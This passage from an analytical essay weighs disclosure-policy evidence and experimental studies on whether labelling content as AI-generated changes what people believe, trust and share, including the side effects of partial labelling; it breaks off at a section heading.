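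A closer equivalent to the restaurant grade would be a grade for the companies that make AI tools and run platforms. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded test files, platforms differed widely in how many they labelled. An independent body could repeat such tests and publish a letter grade for each platform. If the testers kept their files secret, platforms would have to get better at recognising AI content to improve their grades. Few users would probably switch platforms over a poor grade, but advertisers and regulators might take notice.

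### Whether disclosure fails as a method

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think mandated disclosure fails even when lawmakers design it well. Ben-Shahar writes that it "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Their case rests on several premises, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book assumes that disclosure is meant to equip people to make well-informed and carefully considered decisions. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, the law professor Bubb (2015) replies that disclosure can also simply influence people. Psychologists distinguish slow, deliberate thinking from fast, automatic judgement. A mortgage form is useful only to someone who thinks slowly, but a large C for hygiene in a restaurant window can put people off at a glance. Bubb argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main criticism doesn't apply to this second use.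 But a regulator who wants to influence people has to know which choices to encourage. That is easy with dirty kitchens and much harder with AI images, many of which are harmless.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that people don't want to make careful decisions. Bubb largely accepts this and repeats some of their evidence. In one study, half of patients wanted their doctor to choose the treatment, and in another, employees typically spent less than an hour designing their retirement portfolio. Their premise is convincing, and it matters more for AI labels than for loans because nobody will deliberate over every post in a feed. It matters less where sellers respond to a minority of attentive customers.

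Their next premise is that simpler notices can't make disclosure work, because complex decisions have no simple summary. A borrower who knows the APR still has to decide whether to prefer a lower rate or a lower monthly payment. The policy scholars Fung, Graham and Weil had already argued the opposite in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, claiming that "targeted transparency" can succeed by giving people simple facts when they need them. But their model was the Los Angeles restaurant grades, and Ho and colleagues point out that the book relied entirely on the evidence from that one county. A 2014 review by Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman found a "paucity of data" showing that disclosure policies work, yet also treated the Los Angeles grades as a model of success. Doubts about whether the grades reduced illness therefore weaken both defences. The payday experiment supports simplicity better,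 because a short list of dollar totals changed what some borrowers did.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure also needs an unlikely series of successes. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must provide it properly, and people must read, understand and use it. This reasoning resembles multiplying the rates at which AI labels are applied, noticed and understood. It is strong wherever each reader has to succeed separately. Trans-fat labels avoided much of the problem because a few dozen food companies could change the diets of millions of shoppers.

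Finally, they say that disclosure displaces better regulation. A legislature can use a notice to avoid a harder decision. But the CARD Act imposed a notice and limits on fees at the same time, and the trans-fat label came before a ban. These cases show only that disclosure doesn't always displace stronger rules.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that lawmakers should abandon mandated disclosure, or at least presume against it. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they urge policymakers to decide which problems really need regulation and what response would help. Bubb would instead test each disclosure and keep those that work. The payday envelopes support Bubb's approach, since a blanket presumption against disclosure could have ruled out a cheap measure that helped. But the CARD Act shows that such tests should also compare a notice with other rules, because a notice can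 be better than nothing and still achieve far less than another rule would.

### What the successful disclosures had in common

The restaurant grades, the trans-fat label and the payday envelope shared most of these four features: a simple rating or comparison, delivery at the moment of choice, a subject people already cared about, and an obvious action to take. The CARD Act notice is a useful contrast.

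| Disclosure | Rating or comparison | When people saw it | What they already cared about | Obvious action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grade | A letter | At the door | Food poisoning | Eat elsewhere |
| Trans-fat label | Grams per serving | In the shop | Heart disease | Choose another product |
| Payday envelope | Dollar totals beside those of a credit card | Just after one loan, before the next | Money | Borrow less |
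| CARD Act notice | Two payment plans and their costs | With the bill, but often not online | Money | Pay more each month |

Four cases can't establish a general law, especially when researchers dispute part of the evidence. The CARD Act notice seemed to have nearly every feature and still did very little. The action a disclosure prompts probably has to be affordable as well as obvious, which may partly explain the notice's small effect. A diner can walk to the next restaurant at no cost, but a cardholder short of money can't easily pay another $30 a month. The payday borrowers with relatively large loans may have had the same difficulty.

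The main strength of AI labels is their timing. A label on the picture itself appears just as people decide whether to believe or share it, which is earlier in the decision than the disclosure on the payday-loan envelope. Labels that platforms put in a separate menu lose this advantage.

An AI label is simple, but unlike a restaurant grade or an APR, it doesn't rank anything. Even China's three grades measure only how certain the platform is that content is AI-generated, not how misleading the content is.

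Whether people already care if something was made with AI depends on the content. People who want to support human artists care about the use of AI in itself. When content looks like news, viewers mainly want to know whether the event happened, which an AI label doesn't settle.

The biggest difference between AI labels and consumer disclosures is that AI labels suggest no obvious action. A shopper who wants to avoid trans fat can pick up another packet, but a viewer can't simply swap a labelled video for a genuine recording of the same event, because there may not be one. The sensible response also depends on the content. Viewers can just enjoy an AI-generated landscape, but they should look for another source before sharing footage of a disaster. A platform could add that advice to labels on apparent news, for example "AI-generated: check a news source before sharing". But checking takes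 a few minutes, and viewers may scroll on instead.

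## Whether AI labels change what people believe or share

AI labels rarely include advice on what to do next, but they could still change what viewers believe. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article arguing that a city's new bus lanes have cut accidents by a third. A reader who learns that AI wrote it might doubt the figure but still come to support bus lanes, or trust the newspaper less but still share the article. Experiments therefore have to separate five outcomes: whether people know that content is AI-made, judge it accurate, are persuaded by it, trust its source, and share it. Studies that seem to contradict each other have often measured different outcomes.

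### Knowing that AI made it

People usually believe a plain statement about who wrote something. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

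Among people who got the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed that AI had written the message, compared with 31 per cent of those who got no label. The label therefore informed about 92 per cent of the people who would not otherwise have known ((94.6 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31)). The best label in MediaScience's test of a video advertisement informed about 20 per cent. But 89.3 per cent of the people who were falsely told that a human expert had written the message also believed what they were told.

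Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found that labels on news pictures did little to correct people's mistakes about where the pictures came from. They showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Some of the photographs had a credit, and some of the AI images had a label. Participants were poor at recalling where the picture came from, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated.

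Even a label that people see may not change how they feel about a picture. In Mitrevska and colleagues' laboratory experiment with 30 people, a brain response associated with re-evaluating what one sees was stronger for faces with a false label. A later signal associated with emotional engagement was the same with or without a label. An experiment this small could have missed a modest change, and brain signals don't show whether anyone would believe or share a picture.

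### Judging it accurate

The best sample for this outcome comes from a British study, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). It surveyed 3,861 adults from a panel that recruits people at randomly chosen addresses, which represents the public better than the volunteers in most online experiments. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of income, on a page that looked like BBC News. For about half of them, the article ended with a round "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

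The label lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4 per cent of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy, but had no significant effect on support for it or on general concern about misinformation.

Half of the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI. This weakened the label's effect, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to do the opposite. By rough arithmetic, the label lowered the article's score by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. Part of the drop may therefore come from unfamiliarity with AI, and if so, it may have shrunk since 2024.

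The British participants read text, while Wittenberg and colleagues tested AI-generated pictures that were misleading, so any drop in belief was an improvement. They report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Suppose answers follow a bell curve and 100 people who saw no label are ranked from least to most believing. A label that lowers belief by 0.2 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of that ranking to about 42nd place.

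In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, with 3,223 people, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. A "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27, and a label saying that fact-checkers had reviewed the content lowered it by 0.23. In the second experiment, a label that combined AI generation with a warning that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34. The researchers call the effects "relatively modest" and expect them to be smaller on real platforms, where labels are less prominent.

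In a survey of 1,354 Europeans and Americans, labels on AI-generated pictures reduced belief in the true claims shown with them as well as the false ones. CISPA, the research centre that summarised the results, reports that participants relied heavily on whether a label was there.

An experiment in China in spring 2024 had a more worrying result. Its 433 participants each rated the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social media platform Weibo. Four posts were true and four were false. Randomly chosen posts had a red notice at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts by about 0.7. People found true posts clearly more credible than false ones without the notice, but this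 difference disappeared when the notice was shown.

The researchers suggest that participants associated AI with objectivity, which helped false claims that sounded factual. They also suggest that people in China view AI more favourably than people in the West do. The notice's wording may also have mattered, because "detected" could suggest that someone had checked the post. The notice was placed at random, so differences between people are unlikely to explain the result, but the setting was narrow. About half of the participants were in their twenties, 64 per cent were women, and most had a degree. The posts had no usernames, likes or comments, and only four were false, which is a small basis for a conclusion about misinformation in general. The result conflicts with most other research, so someone should repeat the experiment with more posts before a regulator relies on it. China has particular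 reason to repeat it because its rules now require such labels on a very large scale.

### Being persuaded by it

Gallegos and colleagues measured persuasion directly, by asking people how much they supported a policy before and after reading a message about it. They chose issues on which few people have firm opinions, to give the messages a good chance of working. They had GPT-4o write one message for each policy and corrected the factual errors in what it wrote.

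The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as without one, a difference of 0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). It rose about a point less with the AI label than with the human label, but that difference could also be due to chance.

For these messages, the label probably removed no more than about 2 points, or a fifth, of the persuasive effect. The result was nearly the same after the researchers excluded everyone who had doubted the stated author, so disbelief in the label can't explain it. The experiment can't rule out a smaller effect, and one point could matter in a close referendum. The label also included the word "expert", which may have offset some distrust of AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about labels without that word. Older participants, however,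 responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

The British experiment is consistent with this result, since its label made the article seem less accurate without reducing support for basic income. Readers can judge an argument by its reasons, whoever wrote it. But viewers have no reason to believe a video of a confession unless the person really said those words, so a label on such a video ought to have a much larger effect.

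### A confession that viewers know is fake

For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky made a deepfake of a fictional local official who appeared to admit taking a bribe. They also filmed a real version with an actor, and a control version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched one version. Some first saw a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others saw a specific warning that this video was one. After watching, participants rated whether the official was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

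| Video | Warning | Average rating for "guilty" | Average rating for "deepfake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating words covered | – | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real | General | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real | Specific (false) | 1.29 | 0.97 |

The deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control video. The specific warning reduced that effect by 1.52 points, or about 63 per cent, a far larger reduction than any label produced in the persuasion experiments. But Clark and Lewandowsky found that the video still influenced even people who said they knew it was fake.

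The general warning reduced guilt ratings almost as much, without convincing people that the video was fake. It seems to have made them more cautious about all video evidence, including the real confession.

These figures come from groups of only 34 to 48 people, and the story may have influenced the answers. Participants knew little about the official apart from the video, so some may have assumed that a story about a bribe would involve a guilty man. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations. In their third experiment, a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, and people who had been warned about the deepfake still leaned towards believing the confession.

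A fake witness can have a similar influence. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two experiments in which a deepfake showed someone accusing another person. A specific warning only partly reduced judgements of guilt, and undermining the witness's credibility did not make the warning work better.

### Trusting the source

An AI label can damage the publisher's reputation. In the experiment by Adena and colleagues, people who thought a news picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less favourable to the outlet in their demand for its newsletter and their view of its quality, even when the photograph was real. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so some people may have suspected the picture because they already distrusted the outlet. The label itself changed average demand very little.

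Publishers may lose more trust if readers discover AI use later than if they are told at the start. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages. Disclosing AI use at the start made the message less credible, and people retained 17 per cent less of its information, but they trusted the institution as much as before. When people learned of the AI use only later, their trust in the source fell substantially. Without a disclosure, readers did not suspect AI in professional-quality messages, so a health agency that expects nobody to find out has an incentive to stay silent.

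LeeYouk and Karahalios cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in whoever disclosed it, whether or not disclosure was mandatory. They also cite research on more detailed notices in news articles, which covered human oversight and accountability as well as AI use. These notices led readers to check sources more often, but also to report less trust and subscribe less.

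### Sharing it

In Wittenberg and colleagues' two experiments, the "AI-generated" label reduced people's stated willingness to share a post by an estimated 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations only, and the data are also consistent with no effect or with a fall of up to 0.18. In the first experiment, the three labels that didn't mention AI did reduce intended sharing. Telling people that content is false or manipulated gives them a clearer reason not to share it than telling them it is AI-generated.

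Other experiments with AI labels had mostly similar results. Gallegos and colleagues found that labels had no significant effect on people's intentions to share the policy messages. LeeYouk and Karahalios report that the labels in Gamage and colleagues' experiment did not significantly change engagement. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) tested labels with different amounts of detail on 105 students. The students found the more detailed labels more transparent but engaged with the posts no differently. Their engagement did vary with how much was at stake in the content.

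The main exception is headlines, which Altay and Gilardi's participants were less willing to share when they carried an AI label. On social media, AI labels can also reduce likes and comments. *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, a summary by the public relations agency Sherlock Communications, reports that people reacted more negatively when AI seemed to have done most of the creative work. But a drop in likes for an illustration isn't evidence that labels reduce the spread of fakes.

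People share posts because they are funny, shocking or useful to a friend, so doubting a post's accuracy removes only one of several motives for sharing it. Someone may share a labelled fake to show how realistic fakes have become. Counting shares does not distinguish that person from someone who passes the fake off as real.

Wittenberg and colleagues also asked whether people would look for more information about the post's topic. On average, their labels made people slightly less likely to do so, though the "AI-generated" label on its own made no significant difference.

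### Why the results differ

The largest effect, in the bribery experiment, came from a prominent warning about a video that was the only evidence for a factual claim. The smallest came from a label on well-supported policy arguments, in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. The type of content can explain much of this gap. A label can remove the reason to believe a claim that rests only on a video, but it leaves an argument's facts and logic in place. The policy arguments also contained no known errors, so readers who checked them would have found little to object to.

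No experiment has compared pictures with text using the same claims, readers and label, so it doesn't follow that labels always work better on pictures. The Chinese posts show that a label can have a large effect on text, though in the wrong direction.

How people encounter a label also matters. Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a warning before the video began, and excluded anyone who failed a question about its content. Wittenberg and colleagues used a small banner below the picture, and their averages include participants who said they missed it at first. Suppose, for illustration, that half of their participants noticed the "AI-generated" label and that only a quarter would notice it in a busy feed. If the label affects only those who notice it, its average effect on belief would fall from 0.14 to 0.07 standard deviations.

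Most of these experiments took place in 2023 and 2024, before labels were common, and they measured responses within minutes. Wittenberg and colleagues say their experiments can't show whether the effects fade over time or with repeated exposure. Researchers could find out by labelling posts in the same people's feeds for several months and testing their beliefs at intervals.

### Origin and truth

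An AI label describes how a file was made, which doesn't establish whether its content is true. A camera can record a staged scene, and an AI-generated diagram can correctly show how a heart pumps blood. Origin still matters in many cases because it affects how strong a picture is as evidence.

Genuine footage of a burning hotel is evidence of a fire because a camera would have recorded something else if there had been no fire. Someone can generate the same scene with AI whether or not the hotel burned. The rule for updating a belief on new evidence, known as Bayes' theorem, makes the difference precise:

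odds after seeing the video = odds before × (chance of such a video if there was a fire ÷ chance of such a video if there was not)

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a fire happened, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees a video of it that looks genuine. If such a video is 20 times as likely to appear when there was a fire as when there wasn't, the odds become 20 to 9, or a probability of about 69 per cent. If the viewer then learns that AI generated the video, and that someone was equally likely to make it whether or not there was a fire, the video is no longer evidence either way, and the estimate should return to 10 per cent, not fall to zero. A viewer who had already heard about the fire from the fire service should remain almost certain that it happened.

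An accurate label should therefore remove only the support the picture gave to a claim. By this standard, viewers in the bribery experiment corrected too little, since their guilt ratings stayed well above the control group's. A fall in belief in true claims is harder to judge. If people believed a true claim only because of a convincing picture, they are right to become less sure when they learn it is AI-generated. To find out whether belief falls too far, researchers need a group that reads the claim without any picture.

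The Chinese result fails the test more clearly. True and false posts had the same origin and the same notice, so the notice gave readers no reason to think better of the true posts and worse of the false ones.

By this test, the label in the persuasion experiment didn't necessarily fail, because readers have little reason to reject a sound argument based on correct facts when they learn that AI wrote it. But a government that hoped to use labels to reduce the influence of large amounts of AI-written propaganda should expect little help from them.

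### When origin matters by itself

For some content, the origin is part of what the audience is asked to believe. LeeYouk and Karahalios draw on journalism's distinction between documentary evidence and illustration. An AI picture can help readers imagine an event that nobody photographed, as a courtroom sketch does, but it becomes deceptive if readers take it for a record.

Apparent eyewitness footage is the clearest example. Even if a flood happened, an AI-generated clip can't show how high the water rose or which street it reached. Viewers may use those details to decide whether to leave home, or a court may use them to decide who was at fault. The label "AI-generated" is useful here, but "not footage of the event" would give viewers the relevant fact more directly.

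With impersonation, the audience needs to know who is speaking. If a caller uses a clone of a daughter's voice to ask her parents for money, the request is fraudulent even if every fact in it is correct. But knowing whether AI was used isn't enough to identify deception, because a politician may approve an AI translation of a speech in a copy of their own voice, and a human impressionist can deceive people without AI. The most useful notice would state whether the person portrayed had approved the words. Software usually can't determine this from the file, but the person could confirm it with a digital signature.

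Buyers also rely on product pictures to show a real object. Someone who books a holiday flat expects the photograph to show that flat, with its actual window and view. An AI image of a more attractive room is misleading even if the flat has the right number of beds. For a plain mug, an accurate AI rendering may serve the buyer as well as a photograph, so an advertiser has less reason to label it.

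Origin matters much less for a policy argument, a weather summary or a textbook diagram, where readers mainly need to know whether the content is correct and who is responsible for mistakes. Readers therefore lose little from the EU's exception for human-reviewed text if the review is thorough. A similar exception for apparent news footage would make less sense, because a generated scene isn't a recording of an event, even if an editor has confirmed that the event happened.

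## What people conclude when there is no label

A label can also change what viewers believe about posts that don't carry one. Someone who has seen "AI-generated" under several pictures may assume that the next, unlabeled picture is a photograph. Such an inference from absence is often sensible. If a menu marks the dishes that contain nuts, a diner can reasonably assume that an unmarked dish has none. But the diner may be wrong if the kitchen marks only some of the dishes that contain them, or if its rule covers only starters.

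### A notice that only brokers had to give

In 2002 the American housing department proposed a disclosure rule that could have led borrowers to make this mistake. A mortgage broker arranges a loan that a lender funds. If the borrower accepts an interest rate above the lender's standard one, the lender pays the broker a premium, which could be about $2,500 on a $100,000 loan. The department feared that brokers were steering people into expensive loans to collect these premiums, so it wanted brokers to disclose them. Lenders that dealt directly with borrowers could earn just as much from a higher rate, but the rule would not have required them to disclose it.

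Suppose a broker and a direct lender offer the same loan at the same interest rate, and each charges the borrower $1,500 up front. Under the proposal, the broker's form would have shown a charge of $4,000, a payment from the lender of $2,500, and a net charge of $1,500. The direct lender's form would have shown only the $1,500.

Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested the idea for the FTC on just over 500 recent mortgage customers. Each person compared two hypothetical loans identified only by letters. Three groups saw different versions of a notice disclosing the premium on the broker's loan, and two control groups saw the same loans without the notice. Everyone made the comparison twice, once with the broker's loan $300 cheaper and once with both loans costing the same.

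| Result | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the cheaper loan | About 90% | 63–72% |
| Would choose the cheaper loan | 85–94% | 60–70% |
| Would choose the more expensive loan | 0–3% | 16–27% |
| Recognised that equal loans cost the same | 95–99% | 49–57% |

Of the people who thought one of the equal loans was cheaper, 75 to 90 per cent picked the one without the notice. If the notice had only confused people, their mistakes should have been evenly divided between the loans.

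Every figure on the broker's form was true, and borrowers needed only the net charge to compare the loans. But the notice drew their attention to payments from lenders, which only one of the two forms mentioned. Participants couldn't know that the other loan might earn its lender just as much, because the rule didn't require that lender to say so, and on a form meant for comparison a missing charge looks like zero.

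No group in the experiment saw the notice on both loans, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from this inference. Some people may instead have added the $2,500 to the cost of the broker's loan. The researchers also shortened the forms to make sure people saw the notice, so the results apply to borrowers who read it. The FTC concluded that it would be better to help people compare the costs of loans, and regulators later restricted the payments themselves.

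The EU's labelling rules create a similar imbalance because they exempt private individuals. A viewer who sees a company's labelled AI video of a flood and a hobbyist's unlabelled one may conclude that the hobbyist's video is real.

### Warnings on false headlines

Researchers first measured this problem in fact-checking on social media. After the 2016 American election, Facebook began marking some false stories as disputed by fact-checkers. The fact-checkers could never check every story, so one without a warning might be true or might be unchecked.

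Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw a warning on six of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered a headline's rating by 0.032. Headlines without a warning were rated 0.011 higher than in the control group, and the increase was about the same for true and false ones.

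A second experiment, with 1,568 people who were willing to share political content, used a much more obvious warning. The researchers stamped "FALSE" in red across 12 of 16 false headlines and left 16 true ones unmarked. When no headlines were stamped, people said they would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false ones. With stamps, the figure fell to 16.1 per cent for the stamped headlines but rose to 36.2 per cent for the unstamped false ones.

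These people may have been reasoning soundly. Only four of the 20 headlines without a stamp were false, compared with half of the original 32, so an unstamped headline deserved more trust than before. Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that a perfectly rational reader would also trust a headline more for having no warning, provided that fact-checkers might have looked at it. But readers who reason this way also trust the four remaining false headlines more.

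### Direct tests with AI labels

*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested whether AI labels have the same side effect. In April 2025, 877 German Instagram users viewed 12 posts, half with news photographs of real events and half with AI-generated or altered pictures. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated how sure they were that the event in each picture had happened.

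Both labels lowered the ratings of the pictures that carried them by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or slightly more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Ratings of pictures without a label rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much.

Whether that rise is harmful depends on which pictures it affected. The increase was 0.024 for genuine photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, which could easily be due to chance. If this difference is real, the labels mostly made people more confident about events that had happened, which is an improvement. But Pawelczyk and colleagues had too few participants to establish the difference, and their sample was young, with an average age of 31, and unusually skilled at using the internet.

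Every genuine photograph in that experiment showed a real event. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey of 1,354 Europeans and Americans, from the same month, also included genuine photographs with false claims, such as one presented as evidence of an unknown species at Chernobyl. Participants judged six posts for each of the four combinations of claim (true or false) and picture (human-made or AI-generated). A control group saw no labels, a second group saw a correct label on every AI picture, and a third group saw labelling that was wrong for one in three pictures.

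People in the two groups that saw labels were more likely than the control group to believe false claims with human-made pictures. Their belief in true claims with human-made pictures did not change. Labels did help people reject false claims with AI pictures, which they did 84.9 per cent of the time with a label and 82.1 per cent without one. But because labels also made people doubt true claims with AI pictures, their overall ability to tell true from false fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 on a measure where zero means no ability. The difference was only just statistically significant.

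The Chernobyl example shows that a viewer can draw two conclusions from a missing label, first that the picture came from a camera, and then that the claim beside it is true. In the group with correct labels, the first conclusion was always right because every AI picture had a label, but the second was a mistake. Even labeling every AI picture would not prevent that mistake, since people can put a false caption on any photograph. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest another explanation, that labels direct people's attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception.

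The two studies had different results for genuine photographs of true stories. The German participants trusted them more when other pictures had labels, while the participants in the larger survey did not. The German effect was small enough that another experiment might not detect it, especially one that asked for a yes or no instead of a rating. The questions also differed. The German participants judged whether an event had taken place, while the others judged a claim in the caption. Only participants in the larger survey were told in advance that the platform had a system for labelling AI images.

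Other experiments have had mixed results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. They attribute this to two reactions that cancelled out: labels led people to infer that other images were authentic, but also made them more suspicious by reminding them that AI images were around. Altay and Gilardi found no such side effect with headlines.

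The side effect is therefore probably real for pictures but smaller than the label's effect. Which reaction is stronger may change as people get used to labels.

### How much an absent label should reassure anyone

The right amount of reassurance depends on how much content is AI-made and how much of that has a label. Suppose a feed has 1,200 posts, of which 300 are AI-made, and the platform labels 100 of those. That leaves 1,100 posts without a label, and 200 of them, or about 18 per cent, are AI-made. If *p* is the share of all posts that are AI-made and *c* is coverage, then

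chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made = *p*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *pc*)

The top of the fraction is the share of all posts that are AI-made and unlabeled. The bottom is the share of all posts that are unlabeled, assuming nobody labels a genuine post by mistake.

| Share of posts that are AI-made | No labels | One third labelled | 60% labelled | 90% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
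| 25% | 25% | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 29% | 9% |
| 75% | 75% | 67% | 55% | 23% |

These inputs are illustrative. One third is close to the measured coverage of deepfakes on subjects where a fake could harm the public, but the share of AI-made posts varies between feeds.

If only a third of AI-made posts are labelled, a missing label is weak evidence that a post is genuine. It should lower a viewer's estimate of the chance that the post is AI-made from 25 to 18 per cent, so the viewer still has reason to check. If 90 per cent are labelled, the estimate falls to about 3 per cent, and a viewer who treats unlabelled posts as genuine will rarely be wrong. A missing label becomes less reassuring as AI content spreads. If three quarters of all posts were AI-made, almost one in four unlabelled posts would be AI-made even with 90 per cent coverage.

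### When partial labelling does harm

Suppose that a viewer without labels would check each post carefully and recognise 120 of the 300 AI-made ones, or 40 per cent. The platform then labels 100 of the 300. If the viewer now assumes that every unlabelled post is genuine and stops checking, the viewer recognises only those 100. Labels harm anyone who reasons this way whenever they cover a smaller share of AI-made posts than that person would have recognised alone. Partial labelling can therefore harm attentive viewers who stop checking, though a viewer who could recognise only 10 per cent would still gain from the same scheme.

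Most people don't treat a missing label as proof, and the experiments measured much smaller changes in trust. Those changes can be weighed against the benefit of the labels:

average change in belief in AI fakes = (1 − *c*) × rise for unlabelled fakes − *c* × fall for labelled fakes

The two effects cancel out when the share of fakes that are labelled equals the rise in belief in unlabelled items divided by the sum of that rise and the fall in belief in labelled ones. For fact-checking warnings, Pennycook and colleagues put this break-even share at about a third of false headlines, although the ratings in their first experiment give about 26 per cent (0.0112 ÷ 0.0436). For AI labels, the German results give about 17 per cent (0.019 ÷ 0.110), or about 11 per cent with the smaller rise for unlabelled AI pictures. Labelling a third of AI fakes would therefore reduce average belief in them, but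 only by about 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1.

This rough estimate assumes that trust in unlabelled pictures rises by the same amount whatever share of AI pictures is labelled, but the German experiment tested only one share, half. The estimate also leaves out genuine photographs with false captions, which labels made more believable in the larger survey.

The average also doesn't show which fakes carry a label. Suppose that 30 of the 300 AI posts are deliberate deceptions and that all 100 labels are on harmless posts. Deceptions then make up 2.5 per cent of the whole feed (30 of 1,200) and 2.7 per cent of the posts without a label (30 of 1,100). A missing label is therefore very slight evidence of deception. Viewers take it as a reason for trust, so the people behind those 30 posts benefit when other creators label theirs.

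Better coverage also makes each remaining unlabelled fake more convincing, so a forger who can strip the marking from a file has more to gain at 90 per cent coverage than at 30 per cent. Platforms should therefore put the most effort into finding fakes whose makers are trying to hide them. Raising coverage is still worthwhile, because far fewer fakes would go unlabelled.

### Telling people that labels are incomplete

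The obvious remedy is to tell users that many AI posts have no label. In their second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told participants that headlines without a stamp could be either true or unchecked. People still became more willing to share the unstamped false headlines, and 38.3 per cent said afterwards that they thought fact-checkers had verified the headlines without a stamp. However, the researchers had also told participants that fact-checkers had covered 75 per cent of the headlines, which gave them a fairly good reason to trust the unstamped ones. A platform that told users it labels a third of AI posts would give them less reason to trust the unlabelled ones.

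People may also rely on labels even when they suspect that some AI content is unlabelled. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67 per cent of the people who saw only correct labels believed that some AI pictures had lacked one. The question may have suggested this to them, but their general suspicion evidently didn't stop labels from influencing them.

Neither study compared people who received an explanation with people who didn't, so a clearer explanation might work. A platform could state its measured coverage beside the label, for example "We label about one in three AI posts". It could also explain that a label describes how a picture was made, not whether the caption is true, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend. They call for research on whether such education would prevent the side effects. Any test should include genuine posts, because a general warning about deepfakes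 also made Clark and Lewandowsky's participants doubt a real confession.

### Labelling uncertainty

Platforms could instead also label posts that they only suspect are AI-made, as China requires. In the feed with 200 unlabelled AI posts and 900 genuine ones, a "suspected AI" label that caught half of the AI posts and 5 per cent of the genuine ones would reduce the chance that a post without any label is AI-made from 18 to about 10 per cent (100 of 955). But it would also be applied to 45 genuine posts, almost a third of all the posts with the new label. Wrongly labelling a witness's video of a police shooting could do more harm than missing several AI-made cartoons.

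A platform could show a percentage for how sure it is that a post is AI-generated. In focus groups held by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, some participants thought a percentage would be hard to interpret, while one group thought it would let people decide for themselves. Viewers would still have to guess whether a post without a percentage had passed a check or had never been checked.

Labelling genuine content would remove that ambiguity. When Pennycook and colleagues added a "TRUE" stamp to most of the true headlines, people no longer gave the unstamped ones extra trust, and only 16 per cent thought that fact-checkers had verified them. But people were willing to share only 35 per cent of the true headlines that had no stamp, compared with about 41 per cent of true headlines in the control group.

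The equivalent for pictures is a notice such as "Captured with a camera", which YouTube shows in a video's description when signed metadata supports it. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "human-made" label for the same purpose. But as long as most cameras and phones don't sign their files, many genuine pictures would lack the notice, and people might start to doubt them. Someone filming a disaster on an old phone would be at a disadvantage, like the broker whose form looked worse than the lender's.

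A platform could reduce that risk by marking every remaining post "origin unknown", but viewers would soon stop noticing a label that appeared on most of their feed. A notice saying that a picture came from a camera would not help with the false claim about Chernobyl. That picture did come from a camera, so it would qualify for the notice, and viewers might believe the caption even more.

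## Remedies that do not depend on each viewer

A notice about where a picture came from works only if each viewer sees it and draws the right conclusion. When notices to borrowers fell short, American regulators and their critics looked for rules that depended less on the borrower. Regulators can make a company prove that its customers understand. Experts or software can read the information for everyone else, or the law can forbid the practice that the notice was supposed to expose.

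### Making companies prove that people understand

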